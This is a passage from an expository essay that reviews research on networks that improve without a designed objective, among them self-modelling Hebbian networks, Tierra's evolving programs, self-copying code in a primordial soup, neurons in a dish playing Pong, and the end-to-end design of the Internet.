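A simulation shows how closely the rules could reproduce the associations of whoever used the web. In *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, Bollen and Heylighen replaced the volunteers with a program that browsed according to a fixed map of associations. It trained 20 separate webs, making 3,000 selections in each. The finished webs had an average correlation of 0.82 with the program's map and 0.79 with one another. The map came from the earlier experiments, so the test is somewhat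 circular, but the map's contents matter little to whether the rules could reproduce it.

The word web absorbed knowledge that its users already had. Its pooled associations might have been better than any one volunteer's, which would count as collective intelligence, but Bollen and Heylighen did not test this. The web also gained a simple integrated memory, because each person's choices changed the lists that later visitors saw, whereas an ordinary web link stays the same however many people follow it.

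The feedback was also narrower than the error-correcting loop that Bollen and Heylighen had found missing. A volunteer who chose a link and immediately regretted it still added 1 to its strength. This did little harm when each page was just a word, which the volunteer could judge before clicking, but on the real web a promising title may lead to a useless document.

### The plan for the whole web

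Bollen and Heylighen hoped to extend their method to the whole World Wide Web, as a first step towards a global brain. They recognised that useless documents would be a problem and called for "quality control". Readers might rate each page, or a link might get its bonus only if the reader stayed on the linked page long enough or followed another link from it. Either way, someone would have to decide what counted as a successful visit.

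There were technical obstacles too. Suppose a reader goes from page A to page B and then to page C, each on a different server. The web's protocol could already pass B's address to C's server, which is enough for the symmetry rule. For transitivity, C's server would also need A's address, and would then have to send A's server a request to strengthen a link to C. Links were also part of a page's text, so a server could not easily add or reorder them. Bollen and Heylighen suggested keeping learned links in a separate list at the bottom of each page. Hyper-G, an alternative system that stored links apart from documents, would have made this easier.

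In 1997 Bollen and Heylighen wrote that minor adjustments to the protocol would be enough to apply the method to the web, and that tests with more realistic hypertext were under way. In the later account, however, they said that the method could not be applied to the web as it then was. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs*, a project page last modified in December 2005, mentions work on rewarding links according to how interesting users found the pages, but still says only that extending the method to the whole web "might produce" an intelligent network. Commercial ranking and recommendation systems did come to learn from clicks, but on behalf of the companies that ran them.

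### Learning without a training signal

The volunteers who trained the word web were following instructions. Some simulations are harder to reconcile with the view that networks need a training signal, because nobody sets a target for the parts and each connection changes only in response to the two parts it joins.

In 2011 Watson, Mills and Buckley, in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, studied simple simulated agents, each of which is always in one of two states, +1 or −1. The states might represent two political opinions, or two goods to trade. A positive connection between two agents means that they do better if their states match, and a negative one that they do better if their states differ. The benefit to agent i, called its utility, is

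u_i = Σ_j w_ij s_i s_j

that is, the sum over all the other agents j of the connection strength times the two states. An agent switches state whenever this would raise its own utility.

Such networks often contain connections that cannot all be satisfied. If A and B should match, and B and C should match, but A and C should differ, at least one connection must go unsatisfied. A large network has many possible compromises. It settles into one where no agent can gain by switching alone, and this is usually far from the best.

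Watson and colleagues then let the agents change their connections as well, much more slowly than their states. If agent i changes w_ij by a small amount Δ, its utility changes by Δ s_i s_j. This is a gain if Δ is positive when the states match, or negative when they differ. An agent looking only for an immediate gain will therefore apply the rule

w_ij ← w_ij + r s_i s_j

where r is a small step size. This is Hebb's rule. The agents arrive at it without trying to help one another or to improve the network.

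In one simulation there were 100 agents in 20 groups of five. All the connections were positive, with a strength of 1 within each group and only 0.01 between groups. The best outcome is for all 100 agents to be in the same state, either +1 or −1, but the network rarely gets there. Once a group has agreed on a state, each member has four connections of strength 1 holding it in place. Even if all 95 agents outside the group are in the other state, they pull on each member with a combined strength of only 0.95. Each group therefore stays in its state, and the network can get stuck in any of 2^20 arrangements (about a million), only two of which are best.

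Watson and colleagues repeatedly randomised all the states and let the network settle again, making a small change to the connections each time. The network reached one of the two best arrangements in 0.08 per cent of trials before these changes and in 95.8 per cent after 150 rounds of them. They scored every result by the original connections, so the network could not appear to improve just because its new connections were easier to satisfy.

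The changing connections must have improved the network's search before it first found a best arrangement, rather than only helping it remember one. With changing connections it first reached a best arrangement after 76 rounds on average, compared with 1,010 when the connections stayed fixed. The weak connections between groups make any two groups slightly more likely to match than to differ. Each time the network settles, the connection between two agents in different groups gains 0.002 if they match and loses 0.002 if they don't. Over many rounds, the effects of chance matches and mismatches tend to cancel out, while the effect of the slight tendency to match accumulates. Eventually the connections between groups become strong enough to make whole groups match.

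Watson, Buckley and Mills (2011), in *Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems*, call such a network "self-modelling" because its connections come to store the patterns in its own past behaviour. They also found the effect without neat groups, in a network of 120 agents with sparse random connections, some positive and some negative. The most common result after learning was better than 99.56 per cent of the results before it.

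### Springs that give way

Agents that seek their own advantage still need an explanation, and in nature it would usually be natural selection. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, removed the agents and simulated a network of weights joined by springs. Real springs are not perfectly elastic, and one that stays stretched for a long time becomes slightly longer. If r is the current distance between two weights and l the natural length of the spring joining them, then l changes at the rate

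dl/dt = c (r − l)

where c is a small constant that depends on the material. A stretched spring slowly lengthens and a compressed one slowly shortens, so each spring adapts to whatever position the weights are in. This plays the part of Hebb's rule, although the material has no goal and receives no reward.

The researchers simulated 300 weights, with springs connecting about half of the possible pairs, and shook the network from time to time. After each shake, it settled into a position that left some springs under tension. As the springs gave way over many shakes, the network began to settle into positions that would have put unusually little tension on the original springs. In 8 runs out of 10, the result was more than three standard deviations better than the average before the springs changed. If the results followed a normal distribution, the original network would have done this well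 about once in 740 attempts.

They also coupled the yielding springs to a second set that never changed and represented an external problem. One problem was equivalent to dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups, which is very hard for large networks. In 8 of 10 runs, the result was more than four standard deviations better than the average without learning. Buckley and colleagues conclude that natural selection is not the only source of spontaneous adaptation, since nothing in the network reproduces or dies. They don't claim that the conditions needed for such adaptation are common.

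### What such networks get better at

These simulations show that a network can improve without a teacher or a reward for the whole. They even suggest how it could acquire a unified objective that nobody designed. In Watson and colleagues' simulations the connections are symmetric, so w_ij = w_ji. Let U be the sum of all the agents' utilities. When agent i switches state, only its own connections are affected, and each of them counts once in i's utility and once in its partner's. Hence, with the original connections,

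ΔU = 2 Δu_i

and every selfish switch also raises the total, even if some other agents lose by it. The spring network has a similar common measure, its total elastic energy, which falls as it settles.

The symmetry matters a great deal because a selfish change can reduce the total when a connection helps one side and harms the other, as junk mail helps the sender and harms the recipient. Watson and colleagues suspect that changing connections would still favour good outcomes on average in many such networks, but they did not test this.

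These networks get better only at settling conflicts among their own connections, including connections that an experimenter has set to represent an outside problem. This can be useful, and Weber and others have used the method on small logic and map-colouring puzzles. But *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese, 2025) acknowledges that the method does not guarantee the best solution and cannot compete with the leading programs for such problems. Generalising from past arrangements works only if good solutions resemble one another in ways that connections between pairs can capture.

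The method also needs a rule by which activity changes the connections. Programmers wrote the rule for the word web, while in the agent networks it followed from self-interest, and in the spring network it came from the material. With fixed connections, the 100 agents would have kept reaching the best arrangements in 0.08 per cent of trials, however often they tried. The method needs disturbances too, because without them the network settles once, and the changes to its connections only make that first arrangement more stable.

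Cables between data centres and ordinary hyperlinks do not change in this way, but the people using them might. Somebody who sees more of the friends they agree with and less of those they quarrel with is roughly following Hebb's rule, and Watson and colleagues give social networks as an example. This may be the best available mechanism for Vinge's network with its "associated users", since it requires no central designer. But the simulations relied on slow changes and repeated shocks that scrambled every agent's state, and it isn't clear that online life resembles this. Even if it does, the network would be learning to reduce friction among its members, which is far from superhuman ability over a wide range of tasks.

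Weber and colleagues nevertheless treat self-modelling networks as models of minimal agency, because the parts develop relationships that let the whole pursue a goal better than the parts could separately. The stricter definition also requires an agent to act differently if its actions stop serving the goal, which these networks don't seem to do. If the connections change too fast, the network can settle into a mediocre arrangement, and the same rule then keeps strengthening it.

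## Network Tierra, evolving programs on 150 linked computers

The yielding springs improved without natural selection, which is the better-known way for something to improve without a teacher. In the 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray tried natural selection on the Internet, to see whether self-copying programs spread over about 150 computers would become more complex if he left them to evolve.

### Programs that compete to copy themselves

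Ray's first system, Tierra, ran on a single machine. It simulated a computer whose memory, usually 60,000 bytes, held a few hundred short programs. Ray wrote the first of these, which only copied itself into free memory. In *What Tierra Is*, he compares processor time to energy and memory to material. Tierra flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from the original. Once the memory was full, a routine called the reaper removed old or defective programs to make room.

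Programs in Tierra that copied themselves quickly left more descendants, which gradually filled the memory without any part of the system scoring them. The original program had 80 instructions. The smallest descendant had 22 and could copy itself almost six times as fast, according to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine. Parasites also evolved, which were about half the original program's size because they had no copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Immune programs then spread and pushed the parasites towards extinction (Ray, 1997, *Digital Biodiversity Reserve*).

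A standard equation describes how selection works here. Let p be the fraction of programs that belong to one variety, r the rate at which each of them makes copies, and r̄ the average rate for all programs. If each new copy displaces a randomly chosen program, then

dp/dt = p (r − r̄)

A variety spreads when it copies itself faster than average and shrinks when it is slower. One that is 10 per cent faster than the rest would grow from one program in 300 to half of them in about 60 generations, unless it died out early by chance. The rate r is just the speed at which a program copies itself in its surroundings, so nobody has to define it, unlike the error E in neural-network training.

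### The hope for a digital Cambrian explosion

Tierra mostly favored small programs. Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, explained that a clever long program could not compete with a simple one of twenty to sixty bytes, because the long one took more time to copy. Ray wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* (2000) that every run entered permanent stasis after a long period of varied adaptation.

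Life on Earth was single-celled for most of its history before the Cambrian explosion, when large animals with nervous systems appeared within a geologically short time. Ray hoped to set off something similar by giving his programs a larger and more varied world. People mostly use their computers by day, so spare processor time moves around the planet with the night, and programs might migrate to follow it. They would have to sense conditions on other machines and avoid crowding together on the fastest one. Ray expected the programs to then drive one another to further complexity. His example was the rain forest that grows on white sand, where hundreds of thousands of species have adapted mainly to each other because their physical surroundings offer little besides sand, air, water and light.

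In this plan the Internet was a habitat, and Ray was not predicting that it would wake up. In *Network Tierra*, Ray (1998) points out that the Tierra software on each machine did not copy itself, mutate or move. Somebody had to download, install and run it, and only the small programs inside it could evolve.

### What the first network program was given

The participating machines were in Japan, the United States, Belgium, England and Switzerland. Tierra ran on them at the lowest priority and slept for ten minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse. Of the speed readings the project collected over 48 hours in December 1996, 37 per cent were zero, meaning that Tierra was asleep on that machine. A program that tried to move to a sleeping machine was lost.

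Ray's team also added an "apocalypse", which killed every program on a machine at random intervals. Migrants could then colonise the empty machine. A lineage that never migrated would eventually die out, however fast it copied itself. The researchers still didn't score the programs, but they had made the behaviour they wanted, migration, necessary for survival.

They gave the ancestor a good deal too. Its 320 bytes of code ran as ten "cells", or threads, which are separate passes through the same program at the same time. Two reproductive cells each copied half of the code. Eight sensory cells collected data on different machines and compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, by the ratio

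processor speed ÷ number of programs already on the machine

The program stored the winner, compared it with the next batch and sent its offspring to the best machine it had found. Ray counted two threads as the same cell type if they ran the same instructions, so the ancestor had two types. He wanted to see whether both would survive free evolution and whether more would appear.

### What evolved

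At first, the programs lost their sensory cells. Halfway through a four-day test in November 1996, a common kind of program had stopped comparing machines and just went down the list of addresses in order. A program sampled at the end had only reproductive cells. A December test had a similar result, with programs that chose their destinations at random beating those that tried to choose well.

Faulty software was part of the reason. Joseph Hart, the project's programmer, found several bugs, including one that restricted every program to roughly the first fifteen machines on the list. A full-scale test in August 1997 also overloaded the lines into some of the sites. The run that finally worked began on 3 November 1997 on sixty machines at ATR, Ray's laboratory in Japan. However, Blakeslee's newspaper report from the time, *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, describes 150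 computers worldwide.

Both cell types now persisted. Programs without sensory cells had tended to multiply their reproductive cells up to the permitted limit of 256, but the new programs, which had both types, kept both tissues small. Blakeslee reported three cases in which a "gene", a section of the program, had been duplicated, with one copy active in each tissue and the two copies slowly diverging. Biologists think this is an important way for complex organisms to evolve. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes various methods that evolved for finding processor time.

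By 2000 the sensory tissue in some programs had divided into two tissues with different tasks, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. Nobody had programmed the third type, so this was a gain in complexity. But evolution had added only one cell type in nearly three years, and it had started from programs that people wrote by hand.

Ofria, Adami and colleagues, an independent group, thought the programs' environment mattered more than the number of machines. In *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms*, they observed that Network Tierra's cell types persisted only when moving between machines was an advantage. They used Avida, a related system in which experimenters can reward programs with extra processor speed for performing logical operations. In 200 trials for each of three environments, threads diverged most in what they executed when 80 operations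 were rewarded, and less when 12 or none were. A bigger network therefore helps only if it contains something that affects reproduction and that a more complex program can exploit.

The project seems to have faded out without a formal end. Ray's publication list, *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications*, includes a 2001 overview of the work and a 2003 book chapter on the multi-celled programs. He then moved mainly to other subjects, such as simulated snake-like robots. In the 2000 article, Ray warned that "Raw computing power is not intelligence". He also acknowledged that no evolved program had ever contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information, and that there was no evidence on whether the digital medium could support anything like the richness of life on Earth.

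Ray was looking for what is now usually called open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes it as the continuing production of new adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity, and adds that researchers have not fully agreed on a definition. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions make researchers choose in advance what to measure, while an open-ended system might produce kinds of novelty they did not think of. By Ray's own account, the original Tierra did not achieve open-ended evolution. A single new cell type is too little evidence to show that the network version would have achieved it.

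### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray's programs could copy themselves from the start, but those in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began without that ability. The researchers filled a simulated "primordial soup" with 131,072 (2^17) strings of 64 random bytes each. Of the 256 possible byte values, ten are instructions in a very simple programming language. These instructions move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or control a loop. Nearly all the other values do nothing.

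In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs strings at random, joins each pair into a 128-byte program, runs it, and cuts it in half again. Instructions and data share the same memory, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. Most pairs do nothing interesting. But if a string S happens to copy itself over its partner F, the result is

S + F → S + S

Both copies can then do the same to new partners, so their numbers can grow exponentially.

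Although the researchers set no goal and gave no rewards, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the researchers removed random mutation and fixed the order of the pairings, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. Replicators took over within the first 128 epochs in only 3 in 1,000 runs, so most replicators were not there at the beginning. The researchers concluded from this that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

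Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including two of the earlier researchers, revised that conclusion in *BFF*. The earlier work had noticed replicators only when they took over the soup. The new study used a detector that tests single programs, so the researchers could compare the soup with plain random sampling.

| How the programs arose | Programs tested per replicator found |
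|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program-length apart. A process that changed only one byte in 200 at each step also did better than the soup when it used the last of these mixtures. The comparison favors random search a little, because people who knew the language had chosen the mixture, and uniformly random bytes did about six times worse than the soup. Still, interaction is evidently not especially good at creating replicators, though it is essential for spreading them, since a replicator that never interacts with another program has nothing to overwrite.

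The choice of language also matters. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators even after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. The chance of generating a particular 25-byte string at random is about 1 in 10^60. When the researchers put a handmade replicator into the soup, it often took over quickly. A SUBLEQ soup can therefore sustain replicators but is unlikely to produce the first one. Having many programs, any of which could interact with any other, did not make up for this.

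### When copying and competence conflict

A program that spreads is not necessarily good at anything else. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tried to evolve programs that could both copy themselves and calculate. They divided 524,288 random programs among 32 niches and assigned each niche a polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic. Programs that gave correct answers were up to about three times as likely to be chosen for an interaction, but they still had to evolve their own way of copying themselves.

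Some programs evolved to do both, but the first successful replicators used all 32 of their bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. It recovered only after a more compact replicator took over and left room for other code. When the researchers built copying into the system, so that programs no longer needed bytes for it, the programs solved more of the hard tasks.

The researchers also varied how much the niches were connected. With no exchange, programs solved only linear polynomials, the simplest ones. When 5 per cent of pairings drew partners from the whole population, solutions to easy tasks spread to other niches and became starting points for harder ones. At 50 per cent, programs solved fewer tasks than at 5 per cent. Moderate connection helped here because the researchers had given the niches problems of graded difficulty.

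### What selection can replace

These experiments weaken the claim that a system needs a designed objective before it can improve. The rate of successful copying can serve as the standard without anyone choosing it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that their soup contained implicit competition for space and running time, despite having no explicit goal.

Selection also assigns credit, though crudely. A change that helps a program spread will spread with it, even though nothing has worked out why the change helped. Friedberg's program, which rewarded instructions one at a time, did worse than chance. Selection instead copies the whole program, which keeps successful groups of instructions together. This also copies useless code, and many programs must be copied and die before the useless code is separated from the useful code.

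Evolution of this kind depends on copying, inherited variation, and competition for limited room. Without copying, a good variant disappears with the program that carries it. If all the copies are identical, selection can't favor one over another, and if room is unlimited, good variants never crowd out poor ones.

Some parts of the Internet meet these conditions. Computer worms copy themselves from machine to machine, although programmers usually make the improvements. Websites and apps compete for users, and people imitate the successful ones. The Internet as a whole does not meet the conditions, because it is a single network without offspring. Likewise, selection changed the programs on Network Tierra, but the network of machines stayed as Ray's team had set it up.

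Selection among parts might still build a new whole, as it did with multicellular animals, if something limited free riding. The ten-celled programs in Network Tierra suggest one way this could happen. All ten cells ran the same code, which reproduced as a unit, so a cell that obstructed the others also reduced its own chance of being copied. Websites do not reproduce together, so one that fills search results with junk can prosper while making the web worse for everyone else.

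### Why replicators are still far from a mind

Even where selection operates, it favours only what helps with copying. In the original Tierra, that usually meant a shorter program. Ray saw in 1995 that evolution on a network was unlikely to produce software for recognising voices or images, since the programs would never encounter any. The programs were also tiny. Several thousand bits is roughly a millionth of the information in the human genome, and selection shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years.

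The programs in Network Tierra came closest to agency when they chose where to send their offspring, because a change in a machine's speed could change the choice. But each program followed an inherited rule that it could not revise. While the sensory system was faulty, programs that relied on it kept choosing bad machines for their offspring until they died. The population improved only because programs that ignored the sensory data replaced them.

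## Living neurons playing Pong with and without feedback

Neurons are more flexible than the programs in Network Tierra because connections between neurons strengthen and weaken with use, sometimes within minutes. Neurons in a dish also form these connections without a designer, and an experimenter can control whether their activity has any consequences for them.

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that let cultured neurons move the paddle in a one-player version of the video game Pong. Several of the researchers worked for Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that develops such systems.

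### How the neurons played

The researchers grew brain cells on chips with about 26,000 electrodes each. Some cells came from the cortex of mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Most cultures started with 800,000 to a million cells. Over the following weeks, the cells became densely connected and began to fire in synchronised bursts.

Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the culture. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 per second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 when it reached the paddle's side. Other electrodes recorded activity in two "motor" areas. Every hundredth of a second, the software compared the two areas and moved the paddle up or down, depending on which was more active. It rescaled the two signals so that a culture with one consistently more active area would not just push the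 paddle into a corner. Unlike a reservoir computer, DishBrain had no trained readout, so any learning had to happen in the cells.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and play went on. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of stronger pulses at random places and times. After a four-second pause, the ball set off in a random direction.

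The cultures played poorly even after learning. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later analysis by Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), reported an average of 69 rallies per 20-minute session. Each miss was followed by eight seconds of random pulses and pauses, which in total took up about nine of the twenty minutes.

### Did the neurons improve?

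Kagan and colleagues measured average rally length (hits per miss) and compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen.

| What controlled the paddle | Cultures, chips or random seeds | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 11 | 138 | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 9 | 101 | Yes |
| Neurons that received no stimulation | 20 | 42 | No |
| Chips with nutrient fluid but no cells | 6 | 80 | No |
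| Computer-generated noise | 3 | 38 | No |

Both kinds of neurons also finished ahead of all three control groups. The human cultures started out worse than the empty chips, so part of their gain was catching up.

In a before-and-after comparison, dividing the reported t statistic by the square root of the number of sessions gives the average improvement in standard deviations. This is 10.44/√138, or about 0.9, for the human cultures and roughly 0.6 for the mouse cultures. These effects are substantial, but the tiny published p-values make the evidence look more certain than it is. The p-value for human cells, about 4 × 10^-19, matches a test that treats all 138 sessions as independent, although they came from only 11 cultures. The researchers also did not randomise the experiments, and they knew which condition they were running.

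Testing empty chips was a reasonable precaution because they had seemed to play well in an early pilot study. The team suspected that the recording electrodes were picking up the stimulation pulses, so it changed the software to ignore all readings during each pulse. Kidney cells, which do not fire, showed no improvement either. The noise-driven paddle moved more than any other but did no better, so more paddle movement alone did not explain the neurons' gains.

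### Taking the feedback away

A second experiment, of 486 sessions, used neurons throughout and varied what happened when they hit or missed:

- With full feedback (n = 27), hits and misses brought the two kinds of stimulation described above.
- With silent feedback (n = 17), a miss brought a period without any stimulation, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. A hit brought nothing special.
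- With no feedback (n = 15), the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. The culture still received the ball's position.

The researchers compared each culture's rallies with its rallies at rest, when its activity moved the paddle but it received no stimulation. Only the cultures with full feedback had significantly longer rallies as the session went on. In the last fifteen minutes, they did better than both other groups, and the silent group did better than the group with no feedback, by a smaller margin. Richer information about the ball had improved play in the pilot studies, but it led to no improvement without feedback.

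This is the most direct evidence so far that connected parts need to receive the results of what they do. But the full-feedback cultures also received bursts of strong stimulation that the others never got, and such bursts can change a network whatever triggers them. A better control would replay one culture's feedback to another, so that both received the same pulses but only the first could influence them. Kagan and colleagues suggest that future work test stimulation decoupled from the game.

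Neurons can also learn some things without feedback. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, rat neurons received 32 inputs generated by two hidden sources. Earlier work of this kind had found that cultures can learn to tell such sources apart, apparently through a form of Hebbian learning, even though their responses have no consequences. The pattern they learn is already in the input, whereas in Pong the ball's position alone does not indicate which motor area should fire, because the experimenters chose which area moves the paddle up.

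### Why random pulses might teach anything

The neurons had no food to gain, and the experimenters gave them no dopamine. Kagan and colleagues chose their feedback on the basis of the free energy principle, a theory developed by Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors. According to the theory, a system that maintains itself in a changing environment acts so as to keep its inputs predictable. If p(o) is the probability that the system's internal model gives to an input o, the "surprise" of that input is −ln p(o). Free energy is

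F = −ln p(o) + D

where D, which is never negative, measures how far the system's current estimate of the causes of its input is from the best estimate its model allows. F is therefore never less than the surprise.

If a pulse is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes, its surprise is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the model had given the electrode a probability of 95 per cent, the surprise would be only 0.05. A system can usually reduce surprise by improving its model, but no model can predict random pulses. The system can then reduce surprise only by preventing the pulses, which in DishBrain means hitting the ball.

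The recordings gave the theory mixed support. As predicted, the neurons' activity was less disordered during play than at rest, and became more disordered after random pulses. But by one measure, silence after a miss made it even more disordered. The silent group also did not improve significantly. Kagan and colleagues call their evidence supportive but not conclusive.

Kagan and colleagues also mention a mechanism that needs no predictions. Rapid pulses after a hit may stabilise recently active connections, while irregular pulses after a miss may disrupt them. A culture would then drift between patterns of activity and stay longest in those that produced hits. Kagan and colleagues think neurons might carry out free-energy minimisation this way, but the mechanism could work just as well if that theory were wrong. If the mechanism is right, swapping the two kinds of stimulation would teach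 a culture to miss, which would mean that the goal of hitting the ball belonged to the experimenters.

Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) offer a more deflationary explanation in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory when embodied in a simulated game environment*. They replaced the neurons with a disc of polyacrylamide gel and used electric fields to mark the ball's position on it. Ions moved quickly towards stimulated areas and drifted back slowly, and the software put the paddle where it estimated ion concentration was highest. Over 21 runs of nearly an hour each, the gel's play improved.

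The gel received no signal for a hit or a miss. Its ions kept a trace of where the ball had been, and the software turned that trace into a paddle position. Improving at Pong is therefore not enough to show that something has learned from its successes and failures. The cultures without feedback also received the ball's position, so they should have improved if the neurons had been working like the gel, but they did not.

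### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title drew more criticism than its data. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, but many readers understand the word as the capacity to feel. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers challenged the central claim that the cultures displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". They considered the widespread negative reaction among scientists legitimate.

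*Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) replied that the word was meant to be deflationary, as a technical term like "surprise" or "belief" in the free-energy literature. It acknowledged that the original paper had left out some earlier work the critics cited, and proposed that papers include glossaries until the field agrees on its terms.

The two sides may disagree more about the word "sentience" than about the cultures. Kagan told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness. In comments for the Science Media Centre, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". The critics still have the stronger argument about the title, because the published definition of sentience is so broad that the gel might satisfy it.

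The experiment is more relevant to agency. An agent would act differently if its actions had different effects, and changing the effects of a hit or a miss did change how the cultures' play developed. A stricter test would reverse the paddle's controls halfway through a session and see whether the culture adjusted.

### Organoids that balance a pole

Brain organoids are small three-dimensional pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave 16 mouse organoids the standard engineering problem of balancing a pole on a simulated cart. Two neurons received pulses that indicated the pole's angle, and the activity of two others pushed the cart left or right. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees.

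The researchers could also stimulate a separate set of 5 to 12 "training" neurons, but only between attempts and only when the average of the last five attempts had fallen below the average of the last twenty. The organoids practised in cycles of about 15 minutes, with 45 minutes of rest between them, and the researchers alternated the type of training from cycle to cycle. They called a cycle proficient if about one attempt in ten lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a standard based on the top 1 per cent of results from a simulated random controller.

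| Stimulation after poor performance | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of neurons chosen by a learning program | 92 | 22.8% |
| Five neurons chosen at random | 68 | 4.4% |
| None | 131 | 2.3% |

The news release *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026) gives a wider gap, 46 per cent against 4.5 per cent. The higher figure comes from experiments that used chosen stimulation in every cycle, so 22.8 per cent against 4.4 per cent is the fairer comparison. Even these two conditions are not perfectly matched, because the program stimulated two neurons at a time and the random condition stimulated five.

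Random stimulation also led to slightly longer balancing times than no stimulation (p = 0.031). The organoids may have learned something from the timing of the pulses, which came only when performance dropped, or the pulses may have helped regardless of timing. The DishBrain comparison also did not rule out this second possibility.

The learning program worked out which pairs of neurons to stimulate by a method called eligibility traces. In a simple version, each pair k has an estimated value V_k and a trace e_k, which rises when the program stimulates that pair and then fades. After each attempt the program applies the rule

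V_k ← V_k + α e_k ΔT

where ΔT is the change in balancing time and α is a small step size. Recently stimulated pairs thus get most of the credit for an improvement, or the blame for a decline. Much of the credit assignment therefore took place in a computer outside the tissue, whereas the DishBrain cultures had to manage without such help. The organoids still had to change in response to the pulses, and they did.

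The organoids' performance fell back to its starting level after the 45-minute rest, according to UC Santa Cruz. DishBrain cultures also improved within sessions but seemed to relearn the game each time, with no robust improvement from day to day. Kagan and colleagues found this unsurprising because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory. David Haussler, one of the organoid researchers, thinks lasting improvement will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use for learning.

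### What the cells brought with them

Keith Hengen, a biologist who did not take part in the organoid study, concluded from it that the capacity for adaptive computation is "intrinsic to cortical tissue itself". If so, that capacity evolved through natural selection. Neurons inherit the molecular machinery that changes their connections and a tendency to form working circuits. The experiments therefore can't show what an arbitrary collection of connected parts, such as cables and routers, would do if it received feedback.

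The neurons' inherited learning mechanisms also complicate comparisons with artificial networks. Khajehnejad and colleagues tested DishBrain cultures against three standard learning programs at Pong, allowing each program 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in one session. The cultures had longer average rallies in the last fifteen minutes. But the programs started with random settings, and 70 rallies gave them very little practice. The neurons already had mechanisms for learning, and their task was only to move a paddle up and down.

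## What the Internet optimises, learns and remembers

Unlike neurons, cables and routers did not inherit any machinery for learning. But the computers they connect receive feedback from the network many times a second and change their behaviour in response. Companies also run very large learning programs on those computers. The Internet is therefore a harder case for Vinge's critics than a bare set of connections would be.

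### How packets travel

A computer that sends a file first splits it into packets, usually of up to about 1,500 bytes, and marks each with its destination address. A router, a machine that joins several links, reads the address, looks up which link leads towards it and passes the packet on. If packets arrive faster than the next link can carry them, the router holds them in a queue. When the queue is full, it discards packets. The router normally keeps no record of the packets it has sent on.

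Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explained why the middle of a network should do so little. Suppose computer A sends a file to computer B. A disk fault, a software error, a bad memory chip or the network itself can damage the file, but checks inside the network catch only the damage that the network causes. B therefore has to calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole file, so that A can compare it with the original file's checksum and resend the file if they differ. Once the two ends do this, making the network perfectly reliable does not make the result any more correct.

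One network at MIT checked every packet on each hop between gateways, and programmers assumed that this was enough. Then one gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its memory, where the checks did not apply. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

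Saltzer and colleagues offered the principle as a guideline, not an absolute rule. If a network loses one packet in a hundred and the sender can only resend whole files, a file of 100 packets arrives intact in 37 per cent of attempts, and a file of 1,000 packets in about one attempt in 23,000. In that case, some checking along the way saves a lot of time.

The principle has implications for credit assignment. The ARPANET, the Internet's predecessor, returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. These acknowledgements were of little use to programs because they didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the program at the far end could report that. Evidence of whether a packet served its purpose appears at the ends of the network, and the Internet has no counterpart to a neural network's training program to pass that evidence back to the cables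 and routers in between.

### Routing without a common standard

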